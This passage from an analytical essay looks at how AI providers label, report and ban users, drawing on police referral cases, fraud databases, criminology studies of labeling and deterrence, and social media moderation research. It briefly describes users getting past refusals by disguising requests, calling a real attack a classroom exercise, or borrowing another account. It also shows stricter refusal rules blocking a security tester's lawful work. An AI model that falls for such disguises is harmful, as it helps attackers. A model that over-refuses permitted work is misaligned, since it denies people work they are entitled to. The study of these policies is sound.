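In both cases, the police reportedly received the user's messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If ChatGPT had suggested a piece of fiction or asked "how would you do it?", the user's answer would look much more like a plan when read alone. Experts interviewed in *Ele contou ao ChatGPT que queria matar o filho e foi preso* (Diniz, 2026) stress the importance of analyzing the full context. Sending both sides of the conversation would be an easy improvement.

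Anthropic appears to report users to the police too. According to Wilkins's *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (2026), a Florida woman faces a second-degree felony charge over violent ideas she described to Claude. The arrest report says an automated system flagged threats against a sheriff's office, and human review followed. Anthropic had not confirmed the case when Tech Times UK covered it in *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026).

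There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an AI company reporting a harmless person to the police on suspicion of planning violence. This is only weak evidence that such mistakes are rare, because police may talk to someone, find nothing and close the matter without telling the company or the press. Even a thorough investigation may not establish whether someone who did nothing would have acted later.

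### What a lower threshold does

A lower reporting threshold catches more people who are dangerous, but the people it adds are less likely to be dangerous than those the provider was already reporting. Suppose a provider refers 200 people a quarter to the police, and 100 of them are planning violence. It then loosens its criteria and refers another 300, of whom 15 are planning violence. Overall, 23% of its referrals would concern a real threat, but only 5% of the additional ones would. The decision to loosen the criteria should depend on the additional 300 referrals, which would alert the police to 15 people who might kill someone but also send them to 285 who are not planning violence.

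These numbers are hypothetical, and whether the trade is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do. Most people would probably accept 285 unnecessary visits to find 15 potential killers if an officer had a short conversation with each person and left. If the police held everyone for 54 days, as they held the Brazilian farmer, the 285 harmless people would spend a total of about 42 years in custody. A visit can also go badly when the person is in a mental health crisis, as many people who write about violence to a chatbot presumably are.

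The provider controls very little of what happens after it reports a user to the police. In the report, it can explain how sure it is, include the whole conversation and ask for a welfare check where that seems sufficient. It can also ask the police what they found, which would give it some of the missing information about errors.

### Two fathers cleared by the police but not by Google

The best-known mistaken reports by a technology company concern photos, not AI conversations. Kashmir Hill described two of them in The New York Times in 2022. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco photographed his toddler's swollen genitals because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video appointment. The doctor prescribed antibiotics. His phone had automatically copied the photos to Google's servers, where software flagged them as possible child sexual abuse material. Google disabled his account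 two days after he took the photos.

He lost his email, his contacts, photos of his son's early life and his phone service, which Google also provided. He appealed and explained the infection, but Google rejected the appeal without giving a reason. Meanwhile, the San Francisco police had obtained a warrant for his searches, location history, messages and photos. He learned of the investigation in December from a letter that said it was over. The investigator had concluded that no crime had occurred.

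Google still didn't restore the account. The father asked the investigator to speak to the company, but the investigator said there was nothing he could do. The second father, in Houston, had taken photos at a pediatrician's request. The police cleared him too, but his account stayed closed. He was buying a house at the time, and his mortgage broker became suspicious when he suddenly needed to change his email address.

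Google stood by its decisions. A company can reasonably hold its customers to a stricter standard than the criminal law does, and a person the police decline to charge may still have broken its rules. But the police had found an innocent explanation for the photos that started the case. Google had quickly reported its suspicion to the authorities but had no effective way to take their findings into account.

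The comparison with AI accounts is imperfect. The law requires US companies to report apparent child abuse images they find, whereas OpenAI applies its own criteria to threats of violence. A ChatGPT ban also does less damage than the loss of an account that runs someone's email and phone. The detection problem is similar, though, because both kinds of classifier have to judge new material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, write that platforms have relied on a few opaque classifiers to find new abuse images. In November 2026 OpenAI released its own classifier and published details of its performance, a rare step that Rodriguez and colleagues welcome. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for the systems that flag violent conversations.

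### Sharing labels between companies

A provider that bans a dangerous user protects only its own models, so AI companies have a good reason to warn each other. In 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. For example, they can tell each other about a new jailbreak without identifying anyone. The companies do not appear to have a shared list of risky users.

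In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI argues that stopping online predators takes coordination between many organizations. It links to Lantern, a program through which technology companies share signals connected to child exploitation, such as usernames and email addresses. Under Lantern, a signal is a lead for the receiving company to investigate, not proof.

The UK has had a shared label of this kind for decades. Cifas, a nonprofit, runs a database in which banks, insurers, phone companies and other members record suspected fraud. A marker against a person can stay for six years, and other members can see it when that person applies for an account or a loan. To record one, a member must have reasonable grounds to believe that the person committed or attempted fraud, and evidence clear and rigorous enough that the member could confidently report the person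 to the police. Members are also supposed to make their own inquiries before they turn someone down.

Mistakes happen anyway, often with people who have let stolen money pass through their accounts. A student might answer an advertisement for a job "processing payments", receive £2,000 of stolen money and forward it as instructed. The bank's record of the transfers looks much the same whether the student was a willing accomplice or was deceived. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles complaints against UK financial firms, has told banks to remove markers when they had little more than suspicion or had not properly asked for the customer's side. Many people find out about a marker only after other banks close their accounts or refuse to open new ones, and they may have to request their own data from Cifas to learn why.

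Like Michigan's fraud system, the student's bank correctly identified what the person did but misjudged why. Sharing the label spreads that misjudgment to companies that never saw the evidence. Being shut out of every bank is worse than being shut out of every leading AI model, since people need an account to receive wages and pay rent. But a bank knows its customer's legal name, whereas an AI company might have only an email address and a device that several people use. Labels shared between AI companies could therefore more easily be applied to the wrong person.

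Cifas members share one database, so when a bank removes a marker, other members stop seeing it. But if OpenAI informally warned three competitors about the tester and later found the contract, it would have to contact all three again, and each would have to find and undo whatever it had done in response.

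## Whether being labeled makes misconduct more or less likely

A risk label may change how the hospital's security tester acts, as well as how police, employers and other companies treat the tester. A provider has an extra reason to label accounts if being labeled discourages misuse, but even a correct label could make the public less safe if it encourages misuse.

Criminologists have studied the same problem with arrests and convictions for decades. Suppose the police catch a 16-year-old stealing a jacket and take him to court. He may be too frightened to steal again. He may also lose his weekend job, make friends with other boys on probation and start to think of himself as a thief. *Implications of Deterrence and Labeling for Police/Juvenile Encounters* (1982), a review of earlier research, compares deterrence theory, which predicts that a strong response makes another offense less likely,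 with labeling theory, which predicts the opposite.

### The premises of the two theories

In 1951 the sociologist Edwin Lemert distinguished primary from secondary deviance. Primary deviance is rule-breaking for ordinary reasons, such as boredom or a need for money, while secondary deviance is new misconduct caused by being labeled a rule-breaker. Howard Becker, another sociologist, developed the idea in 1963 and argued that a label like "criminal" can matter more to other people than anything else they know about a person.

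A label could lead to misconduct by changing a person's self-image. If a boy who is labeled a thief comes to see himself as one, stealing no longer feels out of character. This can happen only if he knows about the label and takes it seriously.

Exclusion from legitimate opportunities works differently, because only other people need to know about the label. A shop might refuse to hire the boy without telling him why. This would lead to more stealing only if the job would have helped keep him out of trouble.

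The label could also change whom a labeled person spends time with. Old friends might avoid the person, or the person might withdraw from them and look for more similar people. Rowan, Fine and colleagues (2023) studied withdrawal and this preference for similar friends among young people in the justice system. Restivo and Lanier looked for changes in self-image, pro-social expectations and contact with deviant peers among 677 juveniles over three years.

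Deterrence theory assumes that people weigh what they could gain from an offense against the penalty they expect. Being caught discourages them if they then expect punishment to be likelier or heavier next time. This effect on the person caught is called specific deterrence. General deterrence is the effect on everyone else, so a lenient policy might help the people it spares but encourage others to offend. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel's *Second chance* cites research on drunk driving as evidence that specific deterrence can work.

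The two theories sometimes agree. Someone who already has a criminal record has less to lose by offending than someone with a clean record. A label could therefore make even someone who carefully weighs the consequences more willing to offend, as *Misdemeanor Prosecution* (Agan, Doleac and Harvey, 2021) points out.

### Trials that sent young offenders to court at random

*Formal System Processing of Juveniles* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and Guckenburg, 2010) combined 29 experiments involving 7,304 young people. It was a review for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that publishes systematic reviews of social research. In each experiment, some young offenders went through the ordinary juvenile justice process, and the others were either released or offered a program such as family counseling. Most trials assigned youths at random, so the groups should have been similar at the start.

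In the table, a negative effect size means more reoffending after formal processing. The last column converts the effect size into the approximate share of processed youths who would reoffend if half of the comparison group did.

| Comparison | Trials | Effect size | Processed youths reoffending, if 50% of the others did |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials, first follow-up | 27 | −0.11 | 55% |
| All trials, longest follow-up | 27 | −0.15 | 57% |
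| Processing or simple release | 14 | −0.04 | 52% |
| Processing or a program with services | 13 | −0.16 | 57% |
| Youths with no earlier offenses | 3 | +0.31 | 36% |
| Groups in which over two-thirds had earlier offenses | 8 | −0.29 | 63% |

Only the results for the longest follow-up and for groups with many earlier offenses are statistically significant. Leaving out two trials with serious problems in their random assignment makes the result for the first follow-up significant too. Apart from the three trials of first-time offenders, the average results show no sign that taking young people to court deters them.

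The evidence that going to court makes youths' behavior worse is weaker than the overall average suggests. The comparison with simple release is the most relevant to labeling, because neither group received special services, and the difference between them was close to zero. Much of the apparent harm of going to court could be the benefit of the counseling that other youths received. Researchers at Michigan State University, who had developed their own program for such youths, ran 12 of the 27 trials with usable data. The average effect was −0.20 in their trials and −0.03 in the rest.

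Court records also can't show whether the processed youths behaved worse or the police watched them more closely. Liberman, Kirk and Kim faced the same problem in Chicago. Researchers in five trials avoided it by asking the youths about their own offenses. Processed youths reported somewhat more offenses, which Petrosino and colleagues take as a sign that behavior really changed. But the 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.40 to +0.10, so there may have been no change.

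These trials test the whole court process, including the label, the hearings and any punishment. Most of the original studies barely described what happened to the youths who went to court, and many of those cases may have ended in dismissal.

### Probation with and without a felony record

Florida judges can sentence someone to probation for a felony without formally declaring them guilty. That person keeps their civil rights and can lawfully avoid the "convicted felon" label. If two people serve the same sentence and only one gets the label, the label might explain a difference in their later behavior.

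Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend* describes a 2007 study of this practice, led by the criminologist Ted Chiricos. It covered 95,919 people sentenced to probation between 2000 and 2002, and judges had withheld the label from about 60% of them. Within two years, 19% of the sample committed a new offense, and the rate was higher among people with the label, whatever their race, sex or criminal history. The label seemed to do the most harm to women, white people and those over 30 when first convicted. Chiricos thought these groups had a greater stake in conforming to society's expectations.

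However, the judges chose who got the label. A judge might have withheld it from a defendant who seemed sorry and had a supportive family, and that defendant would probably have done better anyway. Chiricos and his colleagues adjusted for the characteristics in their data, but court files don't contain everything a judge notices.

*Diversion in the Criminal Justice System* (Mueller-Smith and Schnepel, 2020) makes this criticism of the Florida study and uses a stronger design. Courts in Harris County, Texas, often divert first-time felony defendants by deferring the verdict. The defendant admits guilt and spends a few years under supervision, and the judge dismisses the case if the defendant completes it successfully. The use of diversion changed abruptly twice. A reform in September 1994 cut it by 24 percentage points for some drug and property offenses. In November 2007, voters unexpectedly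 rejected a plan to expand the jail, and diversion of low-risk defendants rose by 18 percentage points. Defendants on either side of each date were similar but had very different chances of getting a felony record.

In both cases, diversion reduced a person's chance of a new conviction over the next ten years by about 45% and the number of new convictions by about 75%. In the 1994 group, it also raised employment by 18 percentage points and total earnings by $85,365. The gains in work after 2007 were not statistically significant.

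There is good evidence that most of this came from avoiding the record. Diverted defendants had the same kind of supervision as convicted defendants on probation, and any difference in time behind bars disappeared within 19 weeks. Many of the additional jobs were in industries that people with felony records have trouble entering. Diversion didn't seem to help people who already had a felony record, although that estimate is too imprecise to be conclusive.

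Deterrence may have contributed too. If defendants broke their agreement, the court could convict them of the original crime, so they had a strong reason to behave. But completed agreements lasted less than three years on average, while the benefits continued for up to 20. Defendants whose cases the court simply dismissed faced no such threat and seemed to benefit about as much. Mueller-Smith and Schnepel therefore think the threat was less important than the record, though they can't rule out that it led to lasting habits.

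In Texas, young Black men with an earlier misdemeanor gained most, whereas other groups seemed most affected in Florida. Perhaps employers hold a felony against these men more than against other people. The Florida pattern might also reflect the judges' choices. Both studies found that a felony record increases reoffending, but their evidence conflicts on whom it harms most.

### Minor charges in Boston

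The Boston study tests a weaker label, a record of being charged with a minor crime. Agan and colleagues examined cases from 2004 to 2018 in Suffolk County, which includes Boston. At a defendant's first hearing, an assistant prosecutor decides whether to pursue charges for nonviolent misdemeanors, such as trespassing or petty theft. Some prosecutors are much more lenient than others, and the office schedules them by availability, so whether a defendant gets a lenient one is nearly random.

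For defendants whose cases some prosecutors would drop and others would pursue, dropping the case reduced the chance of a new criminal complaint within two years by 29 percentage points, or 53%, which implies a fall from about 55% to 26%. Among those without an earlier record, the reduction was 81%. For people who already had a record, the estimates were too imprecise to be useful and, if anything, pointed to an increase.

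Under Massachusetts law, anyone who goes through the formal hearing gets an entry in a statewide database, even if the court never convicts them. Employers can see the entry under some conditions. Agan and colleagues think this record explains most of the effect, because neither the length of a prosecution nor an eventual conviction seemed to account for it. Only 3.3% of prosecuted defendants went to jail or prison, so imprisonment can't explain much either. The effect was larger for the kinds of arrest where police have less discretion, which suggests that people's behavior changed, not just how closely the police watched them.

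The main estimate applies to only about 10% of the defendants, and the prosecutor's name was missing from 67% of the otherwise suitable cases. The team got similar results after inferring missing names from the records of other cases at the same court that day or week. It also studied a later policy change, when a newly elected district attorney stopped prosecuting most such cases. Defendants again had fewer new complaints, and reported crime did not appear to rise, so there was no obvious loss of general deterrence, at least in the short run.

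### Where the results conflict

In Virginia, too, convicting felony defendants without jailing them led to a large and lasting rise in reoffending compared with dismissing their cases, Humphries, Ouss and colleagues (2025) found in *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*. Jailing them reduced reoffending for a short time compared with conviction alone. That fits incapacitation, meaning that people commit fewer crimes while locked up, even if prison doesn't make them less willing to offend.

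Some of the rise in recorded offending after a conviction might come from how officials respond rather than from a change in behavior. In a companion piece, *Understanding the Revolving Door of Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism*, Humphries, van Dijk and colleagues note that prosecutors may be more willing to charge someone with a recent conviction. In *The Short-Term Impact of Formal Controls on Subsequent Offending*, Boers, Kaiser and colleagues (2023) cite research in which punishment had different effects on self-reported offenses and on the official response to them.

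It is also unclear how much of the damage comes from a charge and how much from a conviction. Agan and colleagues attribute the harm in Boston to the record of the charge. But they also cite a San Francisco study in which diversion reduced later convictions even though every defendant already had a felony charge on record. Either avoiding a conviction or attending the diversion program must have made the difference there.

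The results for first-time offenders are the hardest to explain. In Boston and Texas, they benefited greatly from avoiding a record, but in three of the Campbell trials, going to court seemed to help them. The Campbell result could easily be chance, since the estimate from those three trials is compatible with no effect, but it might also reflect age. A court appearance could frighten a 14-year-old who won't look for a full-time job for years, while an adult with a new record may start losing jobs the next week.

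The best evidence for deterrence comes from traffic offenses. Agan and colleagues cite several studies in which imposing or increasing penalties for driving violations reduced later violations. These offenses don't usually create a criminal record. This suggests that punishment deters better when it doesn't also shut people out of work, although drivers and people accused of theft differ in many other ways.

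### A "high risk" label for students

Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System is closer to a misuse risk score than a conviction is, because it estimates what people might do rather than judging what they have done. Each year it gave about 11% of the state's middle school students a "high risk" label, based on more than 40 facts such as test scores, family income and the size of the school. The state wanted schools to step in and keep these students from dropping out, which would make the predictions wrong.

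Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, compared students just above and just below the cutoffs between risk labels. Being labeled "high risk" instead of "moderate risk" raised on-time graduation by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 11.6, so the label might have had no effect or a large benefit. The estimated increase from being labeled "moderate" instead of "low" risk was 2.2 points, which is also compatible with no effect.

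A large harmful effect seems unlikely, since the interval barely extends below zero. This is mild evidence against the idea that a risk label always harms the person labeled. It isn't a clean test of labeling theory, though, because school staff saw the labels on a website and students may not have known their own. The label was also supposed to lead to extra help, so tutoring could have hidden some harm from lower expectations. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that schools had no set instructions for acting on the scores and that the state did not systematically record what they did, so no one can separate the effect of the help from the effect of the label.

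One former student who believed her schools had probably considered her high risk objected to the label itself. She told The Markup that the system wasn't giving such children a chance, because "you're already labeling them" (*Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm*, 2023). Her objection is a reason to be careful about how schools use these labels, but it doesn't show that a label lowered anyone's chance of graduating.

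Perdomo and colleagues also describe a randomized trial with 73 schools in three Midwestern states. After a year, the schools with a warning system had slightly less chronic absence but no measurable improvement in suspensions or low grades. Identifying a student as high risk apparently achieves little if the school has no effective way to help.

The studies also differ in what they compare, and this affects how much each one can reveal about labels.

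| Setting | What differed between the groups | What was similar | Main weakness for judging labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Juvenile court trials | The whole court process, sometimes compared with counseling | The youths' backgrounds | Label, punishment and missing services are mixed together |
| Florida | The felony label | A probation sentence | Judges chose who got the label |
| Texas | The felony record | Supervision and time served | Many diverted defendants also faced a threat of conviction |
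| Boston | Prosecution and the record of a charge | Defendants' backgrounds | Prosecution brings other burdens as well as a record |
| Wisconsin | The "high risk" label and any help that followed | Predicted risk of dropping out | Nobody recorded the help, and the outcome was graduation |

The Texas and Boston studies provide the best evidence that a label can cause misconduct. Exclusion from work is a likely reason for the effect in Texas. Neither study measured self-image.

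### Which effects could carry over to AI accounts

These studies followed defendants, probationers and students rather than AI users, so it would be a mistake to apply their percentages to AI accounts. The mechanisms could still apply, but each depends on conditions that an AI risk label may not meet.

A secret score can't change a user's self-image. If OpenAI told the hospital's tester about a "higher risk" label, the label could have some effect, but a notice from a software company carries much less authority than a judge's verdict in open court. The tester also has a contract to do the work and would probably conclude that the classifier was wrong. A teenager who has tried a few hacking tools out of curiosity might instead be proud if a leading AI company told him he was a cyber threat.

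Exclusion can affect testers who don't know they have been labeled, because the stricter boundary blocks their dual-use requests either way. For now, this harms them much less than a felony conviction would, because they can use another company's model or do the work by hand. A felony record can follow a person from one employer to the next.

The loss will grow as work depends more on AI. Suppose the hospital pays $6,000 for a job that takes the tester 60 hours with a good model and 150 hours without one. Losing the model would cut the tester's pay from $100 to $40 an hour. If clients set prices and deadlines assuming that every tester used AI, the tester might not get the contract at all. A label shared by several providers would then be more like the records in Texas.

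Even so, few security testers would turn to extortion because their hourly pay had fallen. A more likely kind of secondary deviance is breaking the provider's rules to finish lawful work. The tester might borrow a colleague's trusted account, which OpenAI forbids, or describe a real attack on the hospital's server as a classroom exercise. The mistaken label would then have led to a real violation, and if the provider discovered it, the label would seem justified.

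Labeled AI users are probably less likely than young offenders to be drawn into misconduct by new associates. Courts can put young offenders in the same waiting rooms and programs, but AI providers don't introduce labeled users to each other. A user might still go to an online forum for help getting around refusals and meet people there who sell stolen accounts. That would depend on how the user reacted to the restrictions, and a harmless user with an easy legitimate alternative would have little reason to go.

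A label also can't deter an attacker who doesn't know about it. A visible warning could, but only if the attacker values the account. A developer with years of projects in an account has much more to lose than someone who can replace theirs in ten minutes. A warning might also lead the tester to stop asking about login pages altogether, including questions that the standard policy allows.

The "less to lose" argument is a reason to warn users before banning them. A warned user still has an account to lose, much as a Texas defendant with a deferred verdict still had a clean record to lose. The provider has nothing left to threaten a banned user with, unless that user wants to come back.

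Restrictions can also reduce misuse without deterring anyone. A model that refuses to write malware for a labeled attacker will produce less malware, even if the attacker's intentions haven't changed. To tell whether a label has changed someone's behavior, a provider therefore has to look at what the user tries to do as well as what the model produces.

### Two users with the same restrictions

In a hypothetical case, two security testers, Ana and Ben, have the same skills, contracts and account histories. On the same morning, their provider starts applying the same stricter refusal rules to both. It tells Ana that it has assessed her account as higher risk because of repeated requests for phishing material, but gives Ben no explanation.

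Since Ana and Ben have lost the same help, that loss alone can't explain any later difference between them. If Ana becomes more likely to misuse the model, the message has probably affected her self-image or made her resentful. If she becomes less likely to, the message may have deterred her.

Ana might also change her behavior because of what she learns from the message. She now knows that phishing requests caused the problem, so she can stop making unnecessary ones or explain her contract. If she were an attacker, she could use the same information to disguise her requests. Either way, she might be flagged less often, and the provider could mistake better hiding for better behavior. Ben might also guess the reason for the refusals, which would reduce the difference between him and Ana.

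This comparison can't measure the effect of the restrictions, because both users have them. A provider would need a third group without restrictions, and many people in each group. For example, it could randomly divide 300,000 borderline accounts into three equal groups and count how many in each later attempted serious misuse.

| Treatment | Accounts | Later attempts at serious misuse |
|---|---|---|
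| No restrictions or message | 100,000 | 2,000 |
| Restrictions without an explanation | 100,000 | 2,300 |
| Restrictions with an explanation | 100,000 | 1,800 |

With these hypothetical numbers, the restrictions would have led 300 more users to attempt misuse, and the explanation would have led 500 fewer to attempt it. A provider that compared only the first and last groups would see a drop of 200 and might wrongly credit the restrictions. The restrictions might still be worth keeping if they stopped enough attempts from succeeding. Even if the provider monitored all three groups in the same way, it would miss any misuse that had moved elsewhere.

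The provider could test two versions of the message, one describing the conduct ("Several requests for phishing emails triggered these limits") and one describing the person ("We have assessed you as a higher-risk user"). Both would tell users that the provider had noticed their requests, so both could deter misuse. If the second version led to more misuse than the first, that would be direct evidence that the label itself did harm.

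## What warnings and bans do to users' behavior online

No AI provider appears to have published an experiment like the one with Ana and Ben. The closest evidence comes from social media, where companies have warned and banned people for years and researchers have tracked what those people did next. Facebook, like OpenAI, uses classifiers to score what people write and acts automatically when a score passes a threshold. However, a comment that thousands of people can read differs in important ways from a private request to an AI model.

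A user can respond to a sanction in at least four ways.

| Response | What the user does | What the provider observes | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Stops breaking the rules | Fewer flags | Falls |
| Resentment | Breaks more rules out of anger | More flags, unless the user hides it well | Rises |
| Displacement | Moves to another account, provider or downloadable model | Fewer flags on the old account | Continues elsewhere |
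| Self-censorship | Avoids lawful requests as well | Fewer flags and less ordinary use | Little change |

Compliance, displacement and self-censorship can all reduce flags, so a provider can't tell them apart by counting flags alone.

### Facebook comments near the deletion threshold

In the summer of 2022, Facebook scored public comments from 0 to 1 for how likely they were to break its rules on violence and incitement. If a comment passed one threshold, Facebook hid it from anyone who had not changed a setting to see all comments. If it passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted it and warned the author. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) used these thresholds to measure how people react to having a comment hidden or deleted.

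As in the Wisconsin study of dropout labels, the researchers compared people just above a cutoff with people just below it, in this case people whose comments scored close to the deletion threshold. Facebook also deletes some lower-scoring comments after users report them and leaves up some higher-scoring ones, so the researchers divided the change in later behavior at the threshold by the change in the chance of deletion. For example, if crossing the threshold made deletion 50 percentage points more likely and led to 0.06 fewer violations per person, the effect of a deletion would be 0.12 fewer violations.

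The data covered 412 million comments by 1.3 million US adults. The table shows how a deletion affected people with no recent violation, who received only a warning. Each row counts everything since the deletion, and the group of users differs somewhat from row to row.

| Time since deletion | Change in comments hidden or deleted | Change in all comments and posts |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | −0.12 | −4.6 |
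| 14 days | −0.14 | −5.7 |
| 21 days | −0.20 | −4.0 (not statistically significant) |
| 28 days | −0.19 | −2.0 (not statistically significant) |

In the first week, users just below the deletion threshold wrote an average of 13 comments and had 0.23 hidden or deleted. Deletion cut violations by about half and commenting by about a third. Most of the fall in violations came early, but users did not commit extra violations later, even as their commenting recovered.

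People who had already broken the rules once also could not post for 24 hours. In the 28 days after that suspension, they had 0.28 fewer comments hidden or deleted. There was no sign that this second, harsher sanction backfired, though labeling theory suggests it might.

Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on its author. The researchers mention a warning only for deletion, so perhaps deletion changed people's behavior because they knew about it. But Facebook hides milder comments than it deletes, so the difference could also come from the type of comment or person.

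This is strong evidence that an automated sanction can make people comply, at least those near the threshold. Someone whose explicit threats score far above it might react differently. The researchers also counted only what Facebook hid or deleted as violations, so a person who learned to phrase threats more subtly would look reformed, as Ana might if she disguised her requests.

In Facebook threads with 20 or fewer comments, deleting one comment led to almost one fewer violation in the rest of the thread, mostly because other people broke fewer rules. They couldn't see that Facebook had deleted anything, so they presumably just had less to be angry about. An AI model's refusal to write a phishing email in a private conversation doesn't have this benefit, because no other users are reading it.

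### A warning from a stranger on Twitter

Yildirim, Nagler and colleagues (2021), in *Short of Suspension*, tested warnings with a randomized experiment. In the summer of 2020, they identified Twitter users who seemed likely to lose their accounts for hateful language and waited for Twitter to suspend some of them. From the followers of 27 suspended users, they selected 4,327 who used hateful words in at least 3% of their tweets. They randomly assigned each follower to one of six warnings or to none. The warnings were public tweets from accounts with about 100 followers, saying that someone the recipient followed had lost their account and that the recipient could be next.

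In the week after the warning, the share of warned users' tweets that were hateful fell by 0.7 percentage points, about 10% of the average. The effect had disappeared a month later. A message designed to seem legitimate produced the largest reduction, perhaps 15% to 20%. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *Warnings May Reduce Hate Speech on Twitter, New Study Finds* (2021) quotes a version that told recipients "you have every right to express yourself" before mentioning suspension. However, the differences between the six messages were too small to show that one wording was better than another.

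The messages that stressed the consequences of suspension were the least effective, with effects statistically indistinguishable from zero. Yildirim and colleagues therefore suggest that warnings may have worked by making people think about their language, not by frightening them. Twitter's test of a different kind of warning fits this explanation. When Twitter asked people to reconsider a potentially offensive reply before sending it, 34% either reviewed the reply or decided not to send it.

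A warning that prompts a moment's reflection is much more likely to stop someone who is about to insult a stranger than someone who has spent three weeks planning to extort a hospital. A provider that warns both kinds of user could see a large overall drop in flags while the most dangerous people carry on.

None of the warnings appeared to increase hateful language. Yildirim and colleagues cautioned that a warning from a powerful company might provoke more anger than one from a stranger. In the Facebook study, however, the company sent the warnings itself and violations still fell. The effect of Facebook's warnings also lasted longer, perhaps because users had lost one of their own comments instead of hearing about somebody else's suspension.

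### Whether people behave better when a sanction seems fair

Resentment seems most likely when people can't tell what they did wrong. In interviews for *Content Moderation Futures* (2025), one participant complained that TikTok removes videos without naming the rule the user broke. The user can click a button to appeal, but then has no idea what happens. The hospital's tester could be in a similar position after a blocked answer, and might reasonably conclude that the provider doesn't understand security work.

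Explanations seem to help, though the evidence that they change behavior is weaker than it is for Facebook's deletions. On Reddit, a site of user-run forums, volunteer moderators sometimes explain why they removed a post. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert found in 2019 that people who received explanations tended to have fewer problems afterward, and *Throwaway Accounts and Moderation on Reddit* (2025) cites such evidence as a reason for more transparency. But moderators choose which removals to explain. If they more often explain removals to newcomers who made an honest mistake, those users would probably have behaved better even without an explanation.

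Even if an explanation changes people's behavior, they may not be complying with the rule. *Who, Why, and How* (2026) points out that people who keep posting after an explanation may have accepted the rule or may have learned how to get around it. The difference matters more for an AI provider than for a Reddit moderator, because a Reddit user who gets around a rule still has to post something that other people can see and report. A disguised request for malware may produce the same malware as an open one.

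*Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022), the largest study of perceived fairness, surveyed 10,487 people who had broken Twitter's rules and then tracked their behavior. Those who felt more fairly treated were less likely to reoffend, but the relationship, though statistically clear, was very weak (beta = −0.05). If that figure is standardized, as betas usually are, a large increase in perceived fairness would predict only a tiny reduction in reoffending.

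This finding is also a correlation. Someone who broke a rule by accident might both accept the penalty and avoid repeating the mistake, while a committed troll might do neither. Twitter would have had to vary the treatment at random to find out whether fairer treatment causes better behavior. There are other good reasons to treat users fairly, but a provider shouldn't expect a more polite notice to prevent much misuse.

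Chang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil's *Trajectories of Blocked Community Members* (2019) found that after a temporary block, highly involved members were less likely to leave the community but more likely to reoffend soon afterward. This may be partly because active members have more chances to break a rule. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a warning will work best on someone with years of projects in an account, who has more to lose but also more reason to stay and argue.

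### What happened when banned communities moved

A ban can reduce misuse on one service and move the rest elsewhere. *Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studied two Reddit communities that set up their own websites. r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of its members from posting in February 2020. r/Incels, a forum for men who call themselves involuntarily celibate, moved after Reddit banned it in November 2017.

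The table compares the 120 days before each sanction with the 120 days after. The last row covers people who used the same username in both places, and its percentages are calculated from the researchers' averages.

| Measure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted on Reddit before | 80,002 | 18,088 |
| People who posted on the new site after | 38,510 | 2,270 |
| Estimated change in daily posts | −55% | −73% |
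| Typical change in a matched user's posts | −43% | −31% |

Both communities became much smaller, and most of the matched users posted less than before. The average person on the new sites posted more than the average person had on Reddit, but the people who moved had been unusually active to begin with, so the higher average doesn't show that the ban energized them.

Among posts in which r/The_Donald's members mentioned their usual targets, such as Democrats and leftists, the share that a classifier rated as toxic rose from about 2.1% to 3.0% after the move. The share did not change significantly among the Incels. Since r/The_Donald's members also posted less than half as much as before, the total number of these toxic posts probably fell.

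These comparisons are observational, and other events, including the protests after the killing of George Floyd, also affected how much people posted. Other moves had different results. *Investigating the heterogenous effects of a massive content moderation intervention via Difference-in-Differences* (2024) cites research finding that politically polarized users who moved from Twitter to Gettr, a small social network, were generally less toxic, perhaps because they met fewer opponents to argue with. Many people don't move at all. *Reddit Rehab* (2025) reports that only about 15% of affected users left Reddit for good after it banned a large group of communities in 2020.

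The smaller communities are good evidence that bans can work on social media, but the main reason they work may not apply to AI. Someone who posts propaganda needs readers, and not all of them will follow to a new site. A phishing email works just as well whichever model wrote it. How much an AI user loses by switching depends mostly on whether another model is as good, as cheap and as likely to help.

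### People who return under another name

Opening another account is often easier for banned users than changing services. In *Characterizing, Detecting, and Predicting Online Ban Evasion*, Niverthi, Verma and Kumar (2022) studied 8,551 people who came back to Wikipedia after being banned, and compared each person's banned account with the next one they opened.

Half of the new accounts appeared within about five days. They were typically active for three and a half days, compared with 18 for the original accounts, so Wikipedia usually stopped people faster the second time. But 32% of the new accounts lasted longer than the originals. The people behind these longer-lasting accounts chose usernames less similar to their original ones and swore slightly less than before, while the others swore slightly more.

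People who evaded their bans also differed from other banned users before the ban. They had typically been active for 18 days and made 15 edits, compared with four hours and three edits for the others. They also swore less and chose fewer offensive usernames. This suggests that bans work best against careless people with little commitment and worst against patient ones, who are the greater concern for a provider worried about serious attackers.

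Ban evasion could be more common than the study shows, because it includes only people whom Wikipedia caught at least twice. Niverthi and colleagues cite a Reddit estimate that moderators identify only 10% of evaders. The study also leaves out people who came back and behaved well, so it doesn't show how many bans led someone to reform.

The team built a program to detect returning users after an account's first three edits, based mainly on which pages the person edited and how they wrote. It separated returning users from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.85. An AI provider could similarly compare users' projects and writing style. But two security testers at the same firm might test the same hospital using the same templates, and such a program might flag one as the other's second account.

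### Banned AI users who came back or changed tools

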